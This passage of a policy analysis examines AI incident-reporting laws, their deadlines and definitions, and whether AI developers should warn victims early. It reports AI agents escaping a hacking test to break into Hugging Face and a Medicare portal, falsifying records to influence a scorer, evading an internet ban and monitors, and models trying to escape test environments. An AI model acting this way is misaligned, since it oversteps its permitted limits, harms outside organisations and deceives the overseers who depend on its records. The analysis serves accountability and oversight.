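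A developer's fear of reporting depends on whose system is at fault. If it reports its own agent's escape, rivals can use the report against it with customers and journalists. The Forum's limits on use should prevent that, although its brief does not mention a penalty for breaking them. A developer that reports a flaw in a rival's model worries more about helping the rival and getting nothing in return.

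The company with the flaw also has something to fear, and the Forum's limits do little to protect it because they bind only a company that receives a report through the agreement. A company that finds a flaw through its own research can still take it to a customer, a newspaper or the White House, as Amazon did with the jailbreak of Fable 5. A stronger agreement would also require the finder to tell the maker first and give it a few hours to answer before telling anyone else, unless people were in immediate danger.

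Competitors have one good reason to cooperate, since their systems share many flaws. A developer that sends a useful warning can reasonably expect one in return later. This exchange probably works best among a small group of companies that deal with each other often, and it does much less for a start-up that has nothing to offer yet.

### The missing phone line

Most parts of an emergency channel already exist separately or are being developed, such as OpenAI's internal time limits for checking alerts, Anthropic's round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports and the national agencies' phone lines. Nobody has announced a line between developers where a person with authority answers at any hour and the recipient has agreed to acknowledge a warning within a set time. The Forum's brief does not describe one, the published outlines of SAFE set deadlines only for the sender, and the reported plans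 for the standards authority go no further than rules for reporting.

The Forum's six members may have privately exchanged phone numbers for reaching each other at night. Those numbers would not have helped Hugging Face on 13 July, when it had an intruder in its servers and did not know which developer to call.

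## Legal deadlines and what triggers them

No binding deadline applies to any of the channels between developers. Governments have begun to set deadlines for developers to report to them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring the makers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents. None of these laws requires a developer to warn the company whose server its agent has entered.

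The state entries in the table follow the enacted texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; the reporting section of New York's RAISE Act, published as the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. The EU entry combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, which contains detailed commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

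| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline, and what starts the clock | In force | Maximum penalty | Must the developer tell the affected company or other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering the incident | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation; large developers only | No |
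| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above the same size | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats, as reported at signing | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of models above the same size | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief | The reporting section sets no date of its own | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats; large developers only | No |
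| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, from learning of the model's involvement | Duty from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

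All three states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The source for the New York penalties is eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which predates the final amendment of March 2026. In California and Illinois, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that trains a big enough model has the same duty to report, but the penalty clauses don't cover it.

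The Code sets its deadlines by severity. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws require only one report. A developer that later learns more "may" amend it, so it would not have to correct a mistake like the one about credentials in OpenAI's Medicare email.

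### When the clock starts

Each of these deadlines starts when the developer learns something, so none of the laws limits how long detection can take. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal about 54 days before anyone at the company is known to have recorded it, and no deadline would have started during that time.

The laws do limit the decision delay, but how much depends on their wording. SB 53's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, and the law does not define the word. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in when its security team recorded it, by 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia. If OpenAI discovered it only when it had finished checking the facts, a report in late September would still have been on time.

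Illinois closes this gap by running the deadline from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished its checks. New York uses the same test but adds an alternative, 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident has occurred. The sensible reading is that the deadline runs from whichever comes first, but the law does not state this, and a company with a slow review process might argue that it runs from the later one.

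The statute's 24-hour rule applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, and most kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have been hurt. A developer that foresees a first death may therefore have no duty to report it within 24 hours, or at all. CalMatters (2025) describes the rule more broadly, as applying when a company believes that "a risk" poses an imminent threat of death or injury.

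### What happens when nobody has to tell the victim

A developer can obey every law in the table without anyone warning the affected party. In all three states, the official form has fields for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. There is no separate field for the affected party, so an official reading the report may not learn whom to warn.

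Even officials who know whom to warn are not clearly instructed to do so. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may pass it to other government bodies. Neither list includes private companies, and the reports are exempt from public records laws. If the Medicare break-in had been reportable in California, the news would have had to go from the state to the federal government and then to the Australian government, with no deadline for either step.

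Other developers would hear even later. Each state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. These summaries may help researchers see trends, but a developer whose system has the same flaw needs to know within days.

Other laws and contracts may oblige a developer to notify the victim, and SB 53 leaves such duties in place. But a company that must file a statutory form by a deadline will probably do that first, and its lawyers may advise against telling anyone else in the meantime. The voluntary scheme SAFE asks its members to notify affected organisations. A legislature could do the same by adding one sentence to the existing duty.

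Two smaller provisions might help a victim find the right person to contact. California requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them with each new model. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to register three named contacts for questions from government bodies. Hugging Face lacked a similar list of phone numbers in July, but the published version of the Illinois register will leave out the contact details. Members of the public, including victims, can also report incidents to any of the three states, but the authorities have to review only the developers' reports.

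### Whether California's law covered the Hugging Face break-in

The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and wrote in July, soon after OpenAI had admitted its part in the break-in. The definition covers four kinds of event:

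- Someone gains access to, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
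- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The break-in does not meet the first three because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The statute counts a loss of control only if it injures someone, so the break-in does not qualify as one, even though most people would say OpenAI had lost control of its agents when they escaped their test and attacked another company.

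That leaves deception, which has four elements. A developer must report only if all of them are present.

| Element | Evidence that the break-in meets it | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their records | The agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around the ban on internet access | They falsified records to influence the test's scorer, which may count as neither |
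| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception of the developer | The agents were taking part in a test of offensive hacking |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked a real company without human supervision | The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |

Arnold and Llerena considered the last element the hardest to satisfy and called the overall answer unclear. When they wrote, they had no evidence that the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's report in late August provided some, which strengthens the case for deception. The last element is still as hard to satisfy as before. The break-in was certainly evidence that such models can do serious damage, but the statute doesn't provide a baseline for "increased" or a way to measure it.

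Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its findings 16 days later. The office later told the news site that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The last element of the definition makes the office's conclusion defensible, but its published remarks do not go through the definition.

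The office's view may not be final, since only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek a penalty. He has announced his own investigation of the break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A duty to report would hardly have changed the timing in July. OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible and published the next day, while California's deadline would have been 4 August. The duty could have changed what the public learned, but only slightly, because the form requires little information. Arnold and Llerena list questions the form would leave unanswered, including how quickly OpenAI warned the affected parties and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

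Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill and have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

### Whether the EU's rules covered it

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm. The break-in fits none of them comfortably:

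- **Death or serious harm to health.** Nobody has reported any.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Hugging Face matters a great deal to AI researchers, but it is doubtful that a site for sharing models counts as critical infrastructure, and the company recovered.
- **Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** The agents used leaked credentials belonging to real people, which may have broken data-protection rules. The answer would depend on whose credentials they were and what the agents saw.
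- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but the Act sets no amount at which such costs become serious.

The Code of Practice fits better, because its five-day category explicitly covers cyberattacks and the copying of model weights, including by the model itself. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. But a deadline in the Code can't by itself broaden the Act's definition, so a lawyer could still argue that a cyberattack must cause one of the four harms to meet that definition.

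The Act also may not have covered every model involved. Its duties apply to general-purpose models on the EU market, not to models still in research and development. OpenAI could therefore have had a duty to report the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol but not the majority, which ran on its unreleased research model, even though all of them took part in the same attack.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This was prudent, but it does not settle whether the Act required the notice. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in July because its power to do so began on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office opened an investigation in October 2026. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so an investigation can go well beyond what a developer includes in its notice.

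### Rules that wait for somebody to be hurt

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53's reporting system is meant to track "severe or high-risk events". The law's definition of a reportable event covers severe events much better than high-risk ones. Suppose, for example, that a developer finds that someone has copied the weights of its best model to an unknown server. The thief can strip out the safeguards and run the model on private computers, where the developer will never see what happens. The police and other governments have perhaps a few days to find the copy. Under SB 53, the developer need not report the theft until it has led to death or injury, and the developer may never learn of such harm.

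The first criticism of current law in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is that it waits for harm. The paper argues that a rule should not wait when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. International health rules already work this way. A country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

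The paper quotes a slightly broader definition from SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers, under which a theft of weights counts even if it causes only property damage. The definition that governs reports to the state requires death or bodily injury, so the problem is a little worse than the paper describes.

The same gap applies to near misses. If an agent reaches a hospital's control system and a technician happens to disconnect it in time, the developer has learned something every other developer should know, but there is no injury to trigger a report. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it requires the four elements that were hard to establish in July.

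Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults in current rules. Gomez and Machado's shorter essay, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describes three: waiting for confirmed harm, judging each incident in isolation, and using legal tests that staff cannot apply quickly.

Judging each incident separately matters most when one fault causes many small break-ins. An office that received a report from each of Irregular's clients might have dismissed every report as minor and missed the shared fault. EU rules already require banks to assess computer failures with the same root cause as a single incident.

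The legal tests can be too vague or too narrow. An engineer deciding whether an incident infringed "fundamental rights" would need a list of every relevant EU obligation and some way to recognise a violation in her logs. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude many incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm without reaching either threshold.

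Gomez and colleagues also identify a problem with harm that has no beginning or end, which is that no single event starts the clock on a deadline. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest copying banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. The idea is sensible, but regulators would first have to agree on what to count and collect enough data to know what is normal.

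### When an incident should go to other countries

Many of the incidents in 2026 crossed a border. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for international escalation, which an official would work through in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Does it belong to a field that existing rules exclude, such as military use?
3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, the official escalates it at once, without waiting for harm.
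4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the official assesses them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach either of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

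The incident is escalated, reported in a lower-level alert, or discarded. A near miss can lead to an alert, although no American state law would require one.

Of the ten cases used to test the criteria, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which hackers used Claude, was escalated immediately. The Tumbler Ridge case was discarded because ChatGPT might have helped to reveal the danger but did not cause the shooting. Even a rule designed to catch more incidents would therefore not have required OpenAI to warn anyone about the attacker, so duties to warn about dangerous users need a separate trigger.

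The trial was small, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them, so it is weak evidence that officials would reach the same answers. "Loss of control" looks especially unreliable. In one of the ten cases, which the paper classifies as loss of control, an agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code, yet the case produced only an alert. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have gone straight to escalation under the third question, but only if officials agreed that agents that escape a test are out of control. Arnold and Llerena also warn against relying on this phrase. They would let loss of control trigger a report but would not require it. They would also let a report be triggered by any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security.

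### GovAI's proposals and the objections to wider duties

GovAI published its recommendations on 18 September 2026. Apart from better agent attribution, it wants governments to:

- require reports of near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- specify which data developers must keep
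- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The second proposal would make the biggest difference to the 2026 cases, because the Hugging Face, Medicare and Irregular incidents all happened in tests or training. The state laws don't exclude internal use, but the EU's treatment of unreleased models is uncertain. Independent investigation would fill a gap, since METR's remit left out OpenAI's own response. Sharing lessons would help other developers, but only after someone had worked them out. None of the recommendations would require developers to warn the affected party.

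The objection that notices cost too much is the easiest to answer. A short notice takes perhaps an hour to write, and most of the expense is in the investigation, which a responsible company would carry out anyway. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with containing the damage. They also think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, could have relaxed deadlines. A relaxed deadline is reasonable for a report meant to help a government learn from an event, but not for a message telling a victim to change its passwords.

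Over-reporting is a more serious worry. A rule that covered every blocked attempt would produce far more reports than the warnings OpenAI has already sent to over 100 organisations. An office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one, as happened on a small scale with the Services Australia inbox. A rule could reduce this risk without a threshold of 50 casualties by having developers report actual break-ins within days and near misses in a grouped summary every few months. Combining cases with the same cause might reduce OpenAI's warnings to a handful of reports.

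The objection about self-incrimination is the strongest. In Illinois, developers report directly to the Attorney General, who is also the only person who can sue them for breaking the law. The New York office that receives reports must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, and the California office may share them with other state agencies. The reporting sections of the three laws keep reports from the public but do not bar the state from using them against the company. Under American law, companies, unlike individuals, have no privilege against self-incrimination.

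A lawyer may advise that an uncertain case is not a "critical safety incident", and the definition makes that easy to argue. A company does not risk much by staying silent, because the maximum penalty for a first failure is $1 million, about what OpenAI was spending every two days to search its records. The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so it can also avoid them by not looking for incidents. Anthropic found its Irregular cases only because it chose to search its records.

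IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbours in 2024 to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI has suggested a pilot, which is a sensible way to test this. The protection should cover what a company reports promptly and honestly, and should lapse if the company has hidden something. Victims should still be able to claim compensation, since they never agreed to take part in the pilot.

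### What developers promise governments, and the laws still to come

Developers' own promises to governments are mostly vague. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed companies for its safety index, OpenAI answered that it "has developed and continues to improve incident response programs", according to the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This answer doesn't commit OpenAI to any specific action. Promises made in 2026 are a little firmer. For example, Anthropic promised to tell governments about significant jailbreaks and to report Australian break-ins within days.

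California's law could turn some of these promises into enforceable duties. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report. If its framework said "we will notify affected parties within 24 hours", it would therefore risk a fine by waiting a month. This also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A promise made in a blog post or at a hearing is not covered unless the company adds it to the framework.

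Mission Local reported that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the act as the part of a 269-page draft that deals with oversight of the most powerful models. The act's full title includes "Independent Evaluation" and "Reporting".

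A federal rule could replace the state deadlines fairly smoothly. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a designated federal rule that is at least roughly as strict on reporting. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. But if Congress copied the states' definition of an incident, the federal rule would not cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in either.

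Australia has more reason than most countries to write a different definition. On 10 November its government announced mandatory safety and security rules for the most powerful AI systems, with plans for a regulator and criminal penalties. The Medicare break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under the American definition. An Australian law meant to prevent a repeat would have to treat unauthorised entry into a system as an incident in itself, and require the developer to tell the system's owner as well as the regulator.

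## Warning early with partial facts or waiting for a full investigation

American state laws leave a developer to decide when to tell a company that an AI agent has broken into its systems. The developer can call as soon as someone sees a suspicious record, or wait until its investigators have worked out what happened. OpenAI waited in the Medicare case, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later concluded that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The argument for doing so has three premises:

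1. The affected party can limit the harm only once it knows about the incident.
2. Partial facts are often enough for it to protect itself.
3. A mistaken warning usually costs less than a late one.

If these claims are true, a developer should normally warn the affected party before its investigation ends. This conclusion applies only to private warnings. Publishing early needs a separate argument, because a public mistake reaches more people and is harder to take back.

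### Whether the victim needs the warning

Other people can sometimes limit the harm to an unaware victim by stopping the agent or removing a malicious package from a software registry, but they can't make the victim's repairs for it.

A victim may also already know about the incident when the warning arrives. Willison notes that Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them, so the message came too late to prevent much damage.

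Most victims are probably less alert than Hugging Face. Neither Services Australia nor the first two organisations that Anthropic warned had noticed anything. Security chiefs tend to be more optimistic about their own companies. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. Most of them count AI agents as insiders, and they put the average time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours. That average leaves out the break-ins that nobody noticed.

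The claim that a victim must know before it can act is therefore a little too strong, but it is true of any victim that has not noticed the break-in. A developer usually can't tell from outside whether the victim has noticed, so it has to ask, which also warns the victim.

### How much the victim needs to know

Hugging Face's first public notice, on 16 July, is good evidence that partial facts can be enough for a useful warning. The company did not know which model had driven the attack and was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. But it had closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

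The missing facts would not have changed that advice. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the commercial models that had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but nobody needed to know this to replace a token.

A victim needs to know which system the agent entered, roughly when, and which accounts it used. If a developer writes only "One of our agents may have accessed something of yours", the warning is true and early, but the recipient doesn't know where to start looking. A developer that knows only this much should take a little longer to find the address of the server the agent entered.

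Partial facts can also do harm when they reassure people, as OpenAI's premature assurance about credentials may have done in the Medicare case. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) similarly warns that although Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying from its database in the records it examined, this doesn't prove that no data left. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one file-like object that held 136 keys. A first message that mentioned only the 84 blocked attempts would have been accurate but badly misleading. An early warning should therefore list what the developer has not yet checked and leave reassurance until later.

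### What a false alarm costs

A mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. Enterprise Strategy Group, a research firm, found that organisations spend an average of 11 person-hours investigating one alert about a user's identity or login, according to ITPro's *Cyber teams are struggling to keep up with a torrent of security alerts* (2025). A company that sells identity security sponsored the research, so the figure may be too high. But a message from an AI developer about an intruder would probably take longer to check than a routine alert.

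The cost of a late warning varies much more. It may be nothing, if nobody uses the open hole in the meantime, or it may be enormous. The developer has to decide without knowing which, so it needs a rule that takes the uncertainty into account:

warn now if *p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the incident is real, *H* is the harm the victim would avoid by hearing now instead of after the investigation, and *C* is the harm a false alarm would do. Strictly, *C* should be multiplied by the probability that the alarm is false, 1 − *p*, which would make a warning slightly easier to justify.

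The numbers in this example are invented. A developer finds signs that its agent may have broken into a hospital's appointment system. Its staff think there is a 30 per cent chance that it did, and they need ten more days to be sure. If the break-in is real, each day without a warning costs the hospital an average of $20,000, so warning it now instead of in ten days avoids $200,000 of harm. A false alarm costs the hospital $5,000 in staff time.

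| Invented case | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* | *C* | Warn now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible entry to the hospital's appointment system | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Possible download of statistics that were nearly public | 30% | $4,000 | $1,200 | $5,000 | No |
| One of 20,000 weak signals of a serious break-in | 0.1% | $200,000 | $200 | $5,000 | No |
| A weak signal that survives a quick check | about 8% | $200,000 | about $16,500 | $5,000 | Yes |

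In the hospital's case, any probability above 2.5 per cent justifies a warning. The developer's staff could disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 60 per cent and still agree to call. In the statistics case, whether a warning is justified depends on how the developer sends it. An ordinary email that someone can read on Monday might cost the recipient only $500 if the warning proves false, which would make it worth sending too.

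Of the 20,000 weak signals, 20 come from real break-ins. Warning someone about every signal would waste about $100 million of work to avoid $4 million of harm. Suppose a quick check keeps 18 of the real cases and discards 99 per cent of the others, leaving about 218 signals. Warning about all of these would waste $1 million of work and avoid $3.6 million of harm, so checking first and then warning is worthwhile if the check costs less than the $2.6 million difference.

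The same arithmetic gives a limit on how long to check. Checking can save the hospital at most the expected cost of a false alarm, which is 70 per cent of $5,000, or $3,500. Each day of waiting has an expected cost of 30 per cent of $20,000, or $6,000. Checking for an hour is sensible, but after about 14 hours the delay has cost more than checking could save. This assumes that harm builds up evenly. An agent that is still active can do most of its damage on the first day, which would shorten the limit.

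*p* and *H* are hard to estimate, so the rule is more useful for showing which facts matter than for giving an exact answer. In the Medicare case, though, *p* was close to 100 per cent once OpenAI had its internal record of the break-in, so waiting another 29 days could hardly have prevented a false alarm.

### When the first account is wrong

Hugging Face published its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. On 30 July, according to Dubach, it corrected what it had written about third parties. It clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had nothing to do with OpenAI's set-up, and that the outside program the agents had used as a base was not the genuine CyberGym, a related test. Someone unknown had put the program online under that name, with an entry point that the real CyberGym lacks.

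In the same edit, Hugging Face softened its claim about what the agents had taken. It now said the names and files of five datasets "suggest a connection" to the tests, where it had earlier come closer to calling them answer keys. Schneier quoted the corrected wording on 3 August. In another edit, the company distinguished the length of the whole campaign from the shorter time the agents had spent inside its systems.

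These mistakes could have hurt people, such as the researchers who maintain a security test and would not want readers to think they had helped to break into Hugging Face. The cloud company Modal had a similar problem and soon explained that it had not been hacked itself (Khaleej Times, *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm*, 2026).

But the corrections are a weak argument for delaying a private warning. Hugging Face had stopped the intruder two weeks before it published the account, so extra time did not prevent the errors. None of them would have changed what a victim had to do, and they spread because the account was public. If a developer makes such a mistake in a phone call to one security team, it can call back and correct it. Dubach also argues that corrections don't show that public reporting has failed, as long as the company dates them and doesn't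 silently change its claims.

### Details that attackers could use

A warning that explains how the agent got in also shows others how to get in. Warning early is riskiest when the intruder is a person misusing a model, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, because the attackers may already be reading the victim's email and could learn from the warning that they have been noticed.

The developer can avoid most of this by phoning, and by giving the method only to the people who will repair the fault. OpenAI similarly limited the details it published at first. On 21 July it wrote that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in "third-party software", and that it had reported the flaw to the vendor. It named the product, JFrog's Artifactory, a week later. Readers could understand what had happened from the first statement, and the vendor had the details it needed.

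For some flaws, anyone who knows the location can work out the method. If an agent got in through a page that should have required a password, anyone who learns which page it was can repeat the attack. The victim still has to be told which page it was, because it can't protect a page it doesn't know is open.

### Admissions and who pays for them

Lawyers have some reason to worry about a message that begins "our agent entered your server". After OpenAI admitted its part in the July break-in, Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another escaped experiment, which led to a conviction. In Trellix's survey, 69 per cent of the security chiefs were also concerned about their own liability. Most of them do not work for AI developers, but a developer's head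 of security might well feel the same before signing such a message.

The best reply is that most of the liability comes from the break-in itself, which the warning only reveals. The sender can report what the agent did without saying whose fault it was. An early warning can also help the victim limit its losses, which reduces what it could claim. A prosecutor would probably find it hard to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in, since the company believed its agents were offline. A prompt warning would make bad intent even less plausible.

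This reply is weaker if the victim would never have found out, as might have happened in the Medicare case. In the invented hospital case, suppose a warning also exposed the developer to $500,000 in expected legal costs. The warning would avoid $60,000 of expected harm, all of it to the hospital, so a developer that considered only its own costs would keep quiet. The argument for early warning shows that the developer should still warn the hospital, but it doesn't reduce those legal costs. Getting such a developer to warn the hospital would take a legal duty to tell the victim, or a safe harbour that lowers the legal costs of doing so.

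### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of model behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources expected the total to grow. If developers had to make an urgent phone call about each episode, they would have little time for other work.

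The total covers very different episodes, including escapes from test environments, hijacked websites, secret message boards and attempts to get around monitors. Some attempts failed, and some took place in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs, but Anthropic had designed the tasks to be unsolvable without escaping. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can mean many episodes.

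Far fewer episodes have a victim to warn. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* cites Anthropic's first search, which found three cases of hacking in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. OpenAI had informed a little over 100 organisations by early October. The two companies searched different records in different ways, so these figures give only a rough idea of the proportion.

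A developer can start sorting incidents by asking whether the agent reached a system, an account or data belonging to someone outside the company. If it did not, other developers may still have something to learn, but no one needs an urgent warning. If it did, the warning can often be short. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. An affected user needs to know which image was posted, where it was posted and whether it is still there.

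Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the slow pace of the company's disclosures on the amount of material. He wrote on 25 September that OpenAI was trying to "balance our desire for transparency with gaining a clear understanding" of petabytes of records, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. This is a reasonable explanation for a late public report on all the episodes. It is a much less convincing reason to keep one organisation waiting, because that organisation needs to hear about only one episode.

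### What Manifold's 70 days measure

The best-known figure for how long companies take is a median of 70 days from an AI agent's first action to the company's public disclosure. It comes from Manifold Security's ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an AI agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. By 30 October 2026 the ledger had 59 entries, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* They range from escapes from test environments to attacks through widely used software.

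Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". His complaint would be fair if the 70 days measured the wait for a private warning. The ledger counts the days until publication, and a company may have warned the victim long before then. The Medicare case took 97 days to be published, though OpenAI's email arrived after 83. Google's case took about four months, and how long the three companies went uninformed is still not public. The 70 days also include the time before the company detected the problem, when it may have had nothing to disclose.

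The median probably underestimates the typical delay across all incidents. The October ledger could include an agent's break-in from August 2026 only if the company disclosed it within three months, so it omits recent cases that are taking longer to disclose. It also omits cases that companies will never disclose.

Manifold also benefits commercially from a long median, and it chose which cases to include. The start-up sells a product that detects and responds to threats from AI agents, and in April it launched another that maps the tools and software an agent depends on, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026). The ledger is still worth considering because the cases are public and others can check the dates, but it would be better if someone outside the company did so.

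Only 24 per cent of the disclosures in the ledger fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. Victims can mostly manage without those details in the first hours, but other developers need them to look for the same fault. Waiting longer has evidently not produced complete accounts.

Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that putting customers' safety first may often mean contacting the people who use a product before telling the public. A company that did this could warn the victim on the first or second day and still take its 70 days to prepare a careful public account.

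### Warning in stages

A developer can send a short warning before it has all the facts, follow it with updates at fixed times, and publish a full report when the investigation ends. SAFE, the industry's draft reporting scheme, also uses stages, mostly for reports to its own staff and the public.

In the invented hospital case, the developer would send the first warning within hours. The warning would include the server's address, the time of the suspected entry and the account the agent seems to have used. The developer would say that it is not yet sure, advise the hospital to save its logs and change that account's password, and promise another message at noon the next day. Dubach's four labels for claims would suit such messages: "confirmed", "assessed" (meaning a named source's interpretation), "unknown" and "corrected".

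The developer should send the noon message even if it has no news. Without it, the hospital can't tell whether the developer has found nothing or has stopped looking. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer should say so at once, so the hospital's staff can go back to their other work. Withdrawing a false alarm quickly reduces the harm it does, which makes it reasonable to warn on weaker evidence.

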